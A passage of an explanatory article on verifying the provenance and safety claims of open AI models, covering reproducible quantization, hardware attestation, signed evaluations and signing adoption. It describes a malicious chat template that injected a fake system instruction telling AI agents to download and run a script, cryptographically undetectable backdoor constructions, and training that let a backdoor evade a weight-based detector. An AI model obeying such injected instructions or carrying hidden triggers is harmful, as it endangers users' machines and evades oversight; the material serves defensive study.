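
Most weights are far enough from a rounding boundary to keep the same whole number, but a single difference anywhere in the file changes its digest.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an ARM Mac and an x86 Linux computer. Ten runs on each machine produced identical files, but three of the four formats they tested differed between the machines. With floating-point contraction switched off, all four matched. The setting had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference within the margin of error.

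A developer has proposed making this the default in llama.cpp, the program most people use to make GGUF files. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

The importance matrix is a bigger obstacle. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one from the same model and the same sample text. None of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. Using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's own copy of the matrix.

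### What a conversion manifest has to record

Based on these results, the converter should sign a manifest that includes:

- the digest of the full-precision weights that went into the quantizer
- the precision of every tensor
- the digest of the exact importance matrix, with the file itself available to download
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- the quantizer's release, compiler, type of processor and floating-point setting
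- the digest of the finished file.

Older releases of the quantizer also need the processor's exact instruction set. A digest would identify the quantizer program, but someone with a different kind of computer could not build an equivalent program from the digest.

Chen doesn't have to repeat the conversion himself, which would require downloading the full-precision model, about 14 GB for 7 billion weights. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders do the work and publish signed results in a transparency log. If the conditions guarantee a unique output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file, because anybody who doubts the report can repeat the test. SLSA warns that rebuilders must be truly independent, because an attacker could compromise all of them through a flaw in software they share.

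Rebuilders would need to repeat both of Ben's steps. Re-deriving the quantized file shows only that it came from the merged model, 77aa, so the file would still match if Ben had put a poisoned adapter into 77aa. Only repeating the merge from 4b1d and e2f6 would expose him. Liu and Tsai did not test merges, but they did once convert a developer's original weights to full-precision GGUF and get the publisher's exact file, so at least one step before quantization can also be repeated exactly.

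### Near matches and spot checks

Accepting a file that nearly matches the rebuilt one may seem reasonable because honest differences are small. In one test, contraction changed 0.22% of a 4-bit model's weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Random tampering tends to make larger changes, so a statistical test can often distinguish it from honest differences.

A careful attacker can get around this. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million single-step changes, scattered at random through a 1.1-billion-weight model in this format, could pass as normal variation if the verifier doesn't know how the publisher built the quantizer. They also changed the stored numbers for a single word by amounts too small for their test to detect, and the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The IETF draft's error limits for each layer have the same weakness.

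Checking a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If N is the number of blocks, m is the number an attacker has changed and k is the number the verifier checks, the chance of finding at least one change is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million of the larger blocks that GGUF uses. To have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who has changed 100 of them, a verifier must check about 810,000, or 3% of the file. If the attacker has changed only one, the verifier must check 95% of the file. An exact comparison avoids all this.

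### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a report of the run. If Ben quantized his model this way, the report could record that a program with a certain digest took 77aa and 3f18 as inputs and produced d05e. Chen would check the chip's signature and compare the program's digest with those of the quantizers he accepts.

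| | Re-derivation | Hardware-attested execution |
|---|---|---|
| What a successful check shows | These inputs and this process give exactly these bytes | This program ran on these inputs and produced this output |
| What the verifier trusts | The hash function, and their own computer or an honest rebuilder | The chip's isolation and keys, its maker, and whoever approved the program |
| What the verifier needs | All the inputs and a matching environment | The signed report and a list of acceptable programs |
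| If repeated runs give different bytes | The check fails or proves little | It still works |
| What it can't show | That the inputs are harmless | That the inputs are harmless or the program is correct |

Hardware attestation is useful when the inputs are secret or the process doesn't produce the same bytes every time. But the whole proof depends on the chip, and Ben may have physical access to it. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from such chips, and many of their attacks need that access. A report from a cloud provider's machine would be harder for Ben to forge than one from a computer in his home.

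Liu and Tsai prefer re-derivation where it works and would reserve hardware attestation for the rest. This seems right for ordinary GGUF files, because the necessary settings are few and easy to record. Some other quantization methods run on GPUs and may not give repeatable results, so they may need hardware attestation.

Neither method protects against a bad source model. If somebody has designed the base weights to turn harmful when quantized, an honest conversion will reproduce the harm exactly. An attacker could also have deliberately chosen the importance matrix, and both methods would confirm only that Ben had used it.

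### Why training is harder to repeat

The first two links in the chain are training runs, which are much harder to repeat than conversions. Quantizing a model takes minutes on an ordinary computer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. For 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that is:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

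A GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 6.7 years to repeat the developer's computation. A thousand GPUs could finish in two and a half days, but a verifier would have to pay roughly what the developer paid.

Even then, the result would probably differ. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and hundreds of GPUs working together don't always add them in the same order. Each training step starts from the weights from the previous step, so small differences carry forward and can grow. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce a single entry of the importance matrix, even though computing it involves running a model over some text without changing any weights.

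Many developers also keep their training data private, so an outsider couldn't start.

Ana's adapter is easier to reproduce because it is small and she may have trained it on one GPU in a few hours. If she used only deterministic operations and published her data, settings and random seed, someone with the same kind of GPU and the same software might get the same bytes by retraining it.

She could also save her progress at 100 points and let a verifier repeat a few randomly chosen stretches between them. This takes less computation, but the formula for spot checks still applies. If she cheated in one stretch out of 100 and the verifier repeated five, the chance of catching her would be 5%. If the stretches didn't reproduce exactly, the verifier would also have to allow some error, which would give her room to hide small changes.

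Hardware attestation avoids repeating the training run. Protected GPUs could report that a specific training program used data with the digest 90c3 and produced output with the digest e2f6. For a large base model, every machine in the cluster and every transfer between them would need the same protection, because an attacker could alter the weights at any unprotected point. The report also wouldn't show whether the data contained poisoned examples, since it would identify the data only by its digest.

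### Problems that pass to descendants

A provenance chain is useful even when nobody can repeat every step, because it shows which other models to check when one turns out to be bad. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined how far known problems had spread on Hugging Face. The study took 16,977 models flagged by a scanner from the security company Protect AI and traced their parents and children through the tags that uploaders fill in themselves.

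A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Most of the dangers the scanner looks for involve files that can run code when someone loads or uses them. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is a tiny test model made by Hugging Face.

| Direction | What the tags showed | Also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to parents | 3,765 flagged models (22.2%) declared a parent | 57 of them had a flagged parent |
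| Down to children | 136 flagged models (0.8%) had 419 children | 43 of the children |

Models can inherit vulnerabilities, and Nguyen and colleagues take the 57 cases as a sign of this, but those cases make up only 1.5% of the flagged models with a declared parent. In the rest, the problem probably began with the child, for example because its uploader saved it in a risky format, or the scanner missed the parent.

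The children of flagged models give better evidence of inheritance. About 10% of them were flagged, compared with a little over 1% of the 1.4 million repositories scanned by April 2025, using the later count of flagged models. The children were therefore roughly eight times as likely as an average model to be flagged. Some of this difference may come from people using the same software and file formats rather than from anything passed down in the weights.

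Fine-tuned models can inherit their parent's file format. The popular sentiment analysis model lxyuan/distilbert-student is flagged because its file uses Python's pickle format. Of its 24 fine-tuned children, only four had moved to Safetensors, a format that stores only data, and the rest still used pickle. The scanner had not checked most of them, so users could infer very little from a missing warning.

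Some problems in a model pass to the models derived from it, and others do not. Code hidden in a pickle file does not pass into a GGUF copy, because the converter writes a new file with only the weights and metadata. But the code could run on Ben's computer when he loads the original model, and from there it could alter his output or steal his signing key. Anyone who copies a malicious chat template passes it on. Harmful behaviour learned in training can survive in the weights, and changing the file format will not remove it.

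The tags are a poor way to trace any of this. Nearly 78% of the flagged models declared no parent, and the data can't show how many really had none. That figure covers only flagged models, but, as noted earlier, more than 60% of all models also had no documented parent. The tags also identify parents by name instead of by digest, so they could not show whether Ben had used a harmful early version of Ana's adapter or a corrected one.

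Nguyen and colleagues found that warnings about a flagged model do not reach the people who use its descendants. They propose vulnerability records that software can read and pass from each model to its descendants. With a provenance chain, a warning about e2f6 would pass from Ana's adapter to Ben's merged model, then to his quantized file and to Chen. Chen's software could also reject Ben's file after a key theft because it was built from the poisoned adapter, even though Ben's own signature was still valid. This would work only if Ben had listed the adapter he actually used.

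## Signed claims about what a model does

Suppose Chen successfully verifies every link in Ben's chain. He now has good evidence of where the file came from, but he also wants to know whether the model is accurate and safe to use. Ben can sign claims about these too, such as "this model scores 80% on test T" or "this model contains no backdoor". A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

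Chen's verifier never runs the model, so it accepts an invented score as well as a real one. The model's behaviour includes its response to every possible prompt, and even Ben has tried only a few prompts.

### The malicious files of November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) gives Malspark's own description of the poisoned GGUF files, which came from two accounts that worked differently.

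An account called Mir2k uploaded the two models that carried a Windows program and asked users to run it. It compressed the program in one of them, which removed the patterns virus scanners look for. 黃 describes the first uploads as clean, but according to Düzgün the program was there before the template changed.

The other account, timdedid, uploaded three models with no program inside. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any AI agent that could run commands.

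Either account could have signed its files together with the claim "safe to run", and the signatures would have been valid. The timdedid account could also have included a true test score. Its template did nothing unusual until the trigger appeared, so anyone who repeated an ordinary test would probably have confirmed the score.

The figures for this attack come from Malspark, which also makes the scanner that finds such files. Its count of five models includes only those the scanner could recognise. The report's title calls downloads "victims", although, according to the report itself, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many of those who downloaded a Mir2k model may never have run the command.

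KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report, independently confirmed part of the story. After Hugging Face disabled the repositories, one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file because its SHA-256 digest matched the one Malspark had published. A signed warning naming this digest would have covered both copies, so signed claims about behaviour can be useful when they come from someone other than the publisher.

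### Which claims others can check

Some claims are much easier to check than others:

| Signed claim | How somebody else can check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The chat template is identical to the base model's" | Compare the two | Whether the base model's template is safe |
| "It scores 80% on public test T" | Run T again | Whether the model saw the questions in training |
| "It scores 80% on evaluator E's hidden test" | Ask E, or trust E | E's honesty and competence |
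| "It fails on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary prompts" | Test a new random sample | Rare prompts, and prompts unlike the sample |
| "It contains no backdoor" | No complete test exists | Every prompt that nobody has tried |

Even a public score is repeatable only if Ben's claim includes the digest of the model file, the version of the test, the scoring program, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. A small difference on a rerun doesn't mean he lied, since random word choices and rounding can both change a few answers.

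Evaluators keep tests hidden so that nobody can train a model on the questions, so Chen can't repeat the test and has to trust the evaluator. The evaluator can publish in advance a digest of the questions combined with a secret random number, which keeps anyone from confirming guesses at the questions. The digest stops the evaluator from swapping the questions later, but doesn't show that the questions were good.

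Ben can also mislead people with true scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose his model would answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and each evaluator draws 1,000 of them at random. The typical error in one score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

If Ben goes to 20 evaluators, the best score will on average be about 82.4%, which is 1.87 times that error above the true figure. He can publish that score with a genuine signature from an honest evaluator and leave out the other 19. Evaluators could prevent this by publishing every result, including those the publisher dislikes.

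### What random tests can rule out

Suppose Ben tries 3,000 random prompts and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

The bound is approximately 3/n. Ben can honestly sign "no failures in 3,000 random prompts from this collection", and Chen can work out the bound of 0.1% himself. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million similar prompts a day would still fail on 1,000 of them.

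A backdoor can be far rarer than that. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10¹² prompts, and Ben runs a million random tests. His chance of meeting it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is one in a million. For a 95% chance he would need about 3 × 10¹² tests, which would take 95 years at 1,000 tests a second.

Real triggers can be rarer still. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:" in a small language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

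A low average failure rate on random prompts gives no protection against an attacker who knows the trigger, because they can use it every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank finds the model accurate on a sample of applications, but the company can still secretly sell applicants a tiny change to the loan amount that guarantees approval.

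### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The bank might not be able to find the backdoor even by examining the model instead of testing it at random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in some cases this is impossible for anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. They proved this in two ways for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

One backdoor construction hides a digital signature check inside the model. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature.

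This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so anyone who relies on signed manifests has already accepted it. The guarantee covers only testers who send inputs and read the answers. Someone who examined the model's structure might notice the added check but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

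The other construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of this sum:

w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

An honest trainer draws the g values at random and then learns the w values from data. A dishonest trainer instead draws the g values from a special distribution that contains a secret key. Adding the key to any input flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard enough to base encryption on.

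Here the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could insist on proof that the company had used the right data and training program and still receive a backdoored model. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this kind of result to networks with many layers. They require that:

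- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m
- the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

If the first layer compresses strongly enough, honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the cosine construction, because people without its key can find inputs that fool the network at least as well as those found with the key.

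They suggest a benign use for their backdoor, which is to prove who trained a model. Only the trainer can supply a pair of inputs that nearly collide, and a verifier can check the pair by running the model twice. For models of this type, the pair could serve as evidence of origin without a separate signature file.

The theorems show that examining all of a model's weights and finding nothing can't, in general, prove that the model has no backdoor. None of these results shows that someone can hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary language model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an extension to some language models, but consider its cryptography far from practical.

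Many real attackers use the cruder method of adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such backdoors can't be secret in the same way. The training program has to learn a rule for recognizing the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the program to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor by poisoning the data.

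Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. But the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and Chen has none because he doesn't know whether there is a trigger. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might not need to find a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

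Their method builds on an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 27 + 45. The user can avoid asking that question by picking a random number, say 60:

1. Ask for 27 + 60. The answer is 87.
2. Ask for 45 − 60. The answer is 85, because the program works modulo 100.
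3. Ask for 87 + 85. The answer is 72, which is also 27 + 45.

The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. If the program is wrong on 15% of questions, scattered at random, each attempt fails at most about 45% of the time, and enough repetitions make an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for machine learning models when the true answers are close to certain kinds of function, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Their method needs only the suspect model's answers and assumes nothing about its inner workings. But someone has to know that the correct answers have this structure. Nobody has shown how to split a request like "summarise this contract" into random-looking prompts whose answers combine into the right summary.

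A different defence, proposed in the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. It protects only against triggers that change the input less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger.

For language models, the evidence comes from experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes specialised training that made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove them. Either method changes the model's bytes and digest, so whoever cleaned the model has to sign it again.

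### Searching language models and adapters

Researchers have had some success finding backdoors that were not designed to be undetectable. Adapters are convenient to search because they contain only the changes to a base model.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics from the weights of each LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, and trained a simple classifier to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. The classifier made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

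These results don't seem to hold for larger models. Khilar cites a study in which a detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random poisoned adapter a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also needed hundreds of adapters labelled clean or poisoned.

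Chen couldn't use an adapter scanner directly on Ben's file, because Ben has merged Ana's adapter into the base model. Chen could subtract the base model's weights, but quantization has also changed most of the weights slightly, which would probably blur the signs the scanner looks for.

Other methods examine a whole model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a scanner that tries to extract memorised pieces of poisoned training data from a model. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

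Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. With no alarms in 13 tests, the calculation used for Ben's prompts gives a 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 29,000 false alarms in a registry of 2.9 million repositories.

A clean result from this scanner would still be useful evidence about one file. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 poisoned models, or 12%. If Chen initially put the chance of such a backdoor at one in 1,000, a clean result would lower it to about one in 8,000. This estimate holds only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor the scanner was tested on and did not try to evade detection.

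A search for a backdoor's trigger can also turn up similar phrases that don't activate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with 7 billion weights that repeated a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most likely triggers, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a reviewer who only tried those phrases would have seen normal answers.

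### A detector and the attackers who beat it

Khilar's own method tries to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. Fine-tuning a model to react to one word should change the early layers in a way that affects that word unusually strongly. For each token t in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the change acts on it, s(t), and compares this with ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model:

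z(t) = (s(t) − average for clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation for clean fine-tunes

The comparison is necessary because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest z score was for "ledger".

Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new backdoors. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, across two kinds of small model. The method also recovered 12 of 14 triggers when attackers left the scanned layers unchanged during poisoning.

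An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar trained the poisoned model to also keep its detection score low, the method recovered no triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. A signed "no backdoor found" from this detector would therefore have been much weaker evidence once attackers had read the paper. The claim should at least name the detector and its version, so that users can discount it when somebody finds a way around the detector.

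The tests also used an artificial task, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights.

### Proving that an evaluation took place

Chen may trust a test but doubt that anybody ran it on Ben's file. A zero-knowledge proof could settle this. It is a string that convinces a verifier that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data that went into it. If W is the model and T is a hidden set of questions, an evaluator could publish the digests d and t, the score s and a proof that:

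- H(W) = d
- H(T) = t
- Score(W, T) = s

Nobody could feasibly make a valid proof if any of these were false. The scoring rule has to include the chat template and all the settings, or the evaluator could test the model with a different template from the one users get.

The weights in an open registry are already public, so the main benefit of a signed test result is that the test questions can stay secret. If the test is public, rerunning it is simpler than relying on a signed result, unless the model is too big for most users to run.

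The obstacle is the computing needed to make the proof. Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no system for proving that training was done correctly had scaled to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times. The proofs they reviewed covered methods such as logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and some neural networks.

A test involves far less computation than training does. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 7 billion weights and a test of 3,000 questions at 500 tokens each, that gives:

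2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 500 × 3,000 = 2.1 × 10¹⁶

This is about four million times less than the 8.4 × 10²² operations needed to train such a model on 2 trillion tokens, so the limits on proving training don't apply directly to proving a test. The overhead per answer still matters. If proving each answer took a hypothetical ten minutes, proving 3,000 answers would take one machine about three weeks.

The other option is hardware attestation, in which the chip would sign a report containing the score and the digests of the scoring program, the model and the questions. This avoids building a mathematical proof, but Chen again has to trust the chip and its maker.

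Either method gives Chen good evidence that this model earned this score on these questions. An evaluator could still write easy questions, and Ben could still publish only his best result. A backdoor whose trigger is not in the test would leave the score unchanged. Even a proof of the whole training run would not rule out the cosine backdoor, unless it also showed that the random numbers were generated honestly.

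### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

A claim about one component can be true and still mislead someone who combines it with others. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some internal quantity, normally 0, goes above 1. Two adapters each raise it by 0.6. Each adapter passes every test on its own, but a model merged from both reaches 1.2 and misbehaves. Real models are much more complicated, but they can fail in the same way, and someone merging the adapters would not learn of the problem from their signed test results.

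Testing every combination isn't practical. A collection of 1,000 adapters has 499,500 possible pairs, and each pair can be merged in different proportions.

Quantization can have a similar effect. Liu and Tsai mention an attack in which weights turn harmful only at lower precision. The publisher of the full-precision file can truthfully sign its test results, but those results don't apply to the quantized file, even if Ben converted it honestly.

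The parts don't all have to be weights. Arif and colleagues tried their combination of a script and a settings file on fifteen text and image models, and it changed the models' answers without changing their weights. Versions that put the whole condition in one of the two files also worked but were easy to spot.

Ben should therefore attach claims about behaviour to the digest of the finished GGUF file, including its template, and rerun the tests after every change. He can mention Ana's test results, but should say that they apply to her adapter on the original base model. Chen's software can automatically pass warnings down a provenance chain, but it should never do the same with safety claims.

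### What a false claim costs the publisher

The Coalition for Secure AI relies on the threat of lost trust to discourage false claims. It also expects publishers of safe and reliable models to gain market share, and sees it as an advantage that this approach works without strong formal proofs.

The threat only works on publishers who expect users to find them out and have something to lose. In a simple model, a false claim pays if:

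gain > q × L

where q is the chance that users discover the falsehood and trace it to the signer, and L is what the signer's reputation is worth.

Suppose Ana's reputation is worth $50,000 to her and a false claim has a 20% chance of being exposed. Her expected loss from making one is $10,000, so she has a good reason not to inflate a score for a small gain. Somebody whose new account cost $10 to set up has an expected loss of only $2.

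The chance of discovery also depends on the claim. Anyone can repeat a public test, so signing a false score is risky. A false claim that a model contains no backdoor may never be discovered, and if no efficient test can find the backdoor, q is close to zero until somebody uses it and gets caught. Reputation therefore works best for claims that users could have checked themselves.

Disposable accounts are common. Both accounts behind the November 2026 files were new, according to 黃. Later that month, attackers posted pages on Hugging Face advertising game cheats, which led visitors to password-stealing software. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog found 3,501 such pages under 175 accounts, or about 20 per account. The attackers seemed to expect each batch to last only a few days, and prepared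 the next one while it was still up.

Ignoring new accounts would not have stopped them, because they had registered most of the 175 accounts the year before. They then created all the pages in one day. They could also fake popularity, since their GitHub accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars. Signatures would have consistently tied each account's claims to that account, but none of the accounts had a reputation worth protecting.

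Chen could judge an account solely by its record of claims that other people have checked. This record is harder to fake than age or stars, although an attacker can earn it by publishing honest models for a while. Suppose independent testers have confirmed all 100 claims that Ben has signed. If his false claims were scattered at random, the 95% upper bound on their share would be about 3%. But Ben could save a false claim for the file where it would do the most harm.

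Independent evaluators can reduce this problem, since the coalition's scheme lets anybody sign claims about a model. An evaluator with many clients usually has more to lose from any one false result than an anonymous uploader does, and less to gain. But if Chen accepts claims about behaviour only from such evaluators, most community conversions will have no acceptable claims until somebody pays for the tests.

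## How much is signed and who checks it

Signing protects Chen only if the publisher signs the model and Chen's software checks the signature. Most of the available evidence comes from ordinary software, and it suggests that few publishers on open registries sign unless they have to, and that even companies that sign their own products rarely check other people's signatures.

### Early counts on Hugging Face

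The early counts cover signed commits, which are repository changes that the uploader has signed with a GPG key. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) collected the histories of 63,182 models on Hugging Face and found that only 132 (0.21%) had signed commits.

In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues counted individual commits instead. In 2023, uploaders made about 2.02 million commits to the 100,000 repositories in the sample and signed about 1,240 of them (0.06%). Only 296 of those signatures (23.9%) counted as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits.

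Schorlemmer and colleagues needed the signer's public key to test a signature properly. Hugging Face collects these keys from users but does not publish them, and its engineers declined to share them. The researchers found few keys on public keyservers. They therefore counted a signature as valid if Hugging Face's website marked the commit as verified.

In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user pointed out that Git's signature-checking command can give a different result from the website because it can't find some of the keys. The reply was that Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for doing so.

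The 23.9% figure therefore comes from Hugging Face's own checks, and outsiders can't tell why the other signatures failed. Some publishers may have signed with a key they had never added to their account. Without the keys, users also can't check signed commits independently, so the signatures give them little protection if someone breaks into Hugging Face.

These figures are also old, and there doesn't seem to be a newer count. Hugging Face had about 560,000 models at the end of 2023, against 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. It still documents commit signing in *Signing commits with GPG*, but does not appear to have built OMS, the format for signing a whole model, into its uploads or downloads. Publishers can add an OMS signature file to a repository, but users then have to know about it and check it themselves.

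### Rules and tools in four registries

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three software registries. These are their results for 2023:

| Registry | Signed | Signatures that were valid | Signed and valid | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% | Compulsory since 2005 |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% | Optional, with a built-in signing tool |
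| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% | Optional, then removed in May |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.06% | 23.9% | 0.015% | Optional, with no stated policy |

Maven Central's signing rule made a difference. PyPI used the same kind of signature, but its signing rate fell after March 2018, when it removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing. On Docker Hub, signing increased after a September 2019 update made information about images more visible.

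Well-known attacks had no measurable effect on signing rates. In April 2019 attackers broke into Docker Hub, and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, but the signing rate there hardly changed. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest on a software supply chain, made no clear difference in any of the registries tested.

The before-and-after comparisons are only rough evidence, though, because they also show a significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which probably did not cause it.

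Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that dedicated tools improve signature quality, because they found no invalid signatures on Docker Hub. This is plausible, since Docker Hub's tool checks each signature as it creates it. But the researchers could see only whether an image had a signature and counted every signature as valid, so the 100% validity rate is partly a result of how they measured it.

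The Maven figure may be too low because the study counted a signature as a failure if its key had expired by the time of the analysis. Such signatures made up 15% of the Maven signatures from 2023. Across the whole study period, only about a sixth of the Maven signatures with expired keys were made after the key expired, so most of the 15% were probably valid when the publisher made them.

On Hugging Face, 0.07% of all commits were signed, but the share was 15.1% in repositories that already had a signed commit. The researchers think this suggests that getting started is the hard part. Another explanation is that a few people care about signing and do it often, in which case persuading someone else to sign once would achieve less.

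Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend that registries both require signatures and provide a tool for making them. They predict that this would produce many high-quality signatures, but none of the four registries did both, so the prediction is untested.

### Signed commits and signed releases

Signing looks much more common among software commits. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, searched 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.59% of them, but did not test whether the signatures were valid.

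GitHub made some of these signatures on developers' behalf. When somebody edits a file or merges a change on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key. That key appears on commits by 30.4 million authors. Only 0.74% of all authors had signed with what looked like a personal key.

In *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that about 10% of commits to 60 popular projects over five years had a verified signature, excluding commits made by bots or on GitHub's website. The rate was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning projects, the lowest of the four fields compared. The researchers suggest that developers don't know about signing, find it complicated to set up, or have trouble managing keys on several computers.

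Users could not infer how many models have signed releases even from a high rate of signed commits. A developer signs a release to state that its files belong together and are ready for other people to use, but she might sign a commit that saves a half-finished adapter just to show that she made the change.

A repository can also mix signed and unsigned commits. If a stranger uses Ana's account to replace the weights and Ana later signs a correction to her model card, her signature covers a snapshot that includes the stranger's file, even though she may have looked only at the card. The signature stays in the repository's Git history, so unlike an OMS signature file, it does not accompany weights that someone downloads and shares.

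### NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle

Signing is easier in a curated catalogue, where one company controls what goes in. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* announces that the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. However, NVIDIA's security documentation says only that the company has "started" signing and that complete coverage is an eventual goal. Users can identify signed models by a badge on the model's page.

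NIM, NVIDIA's software for running these models, automatically compares each downloaded file with an expected checksum, but it leaves the signature to the user. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the steps:

1. Find the 64-character identifier of the model profile in use.
2. Look up which version in the catalogue that profile downloads.
3. Download that version of the model.
4. Download its signature file.
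5. Download NVIDIA's public certificate.
6. Run the OMS program on all three.

Many users will probably skip this. Those who follow it get the model, signature and certificate all from NVIDIA, so an attacker who controlled the catalogue might be able to replace all three. Saving the certificate once and reusing it would protect later downloads as a pinned key would.

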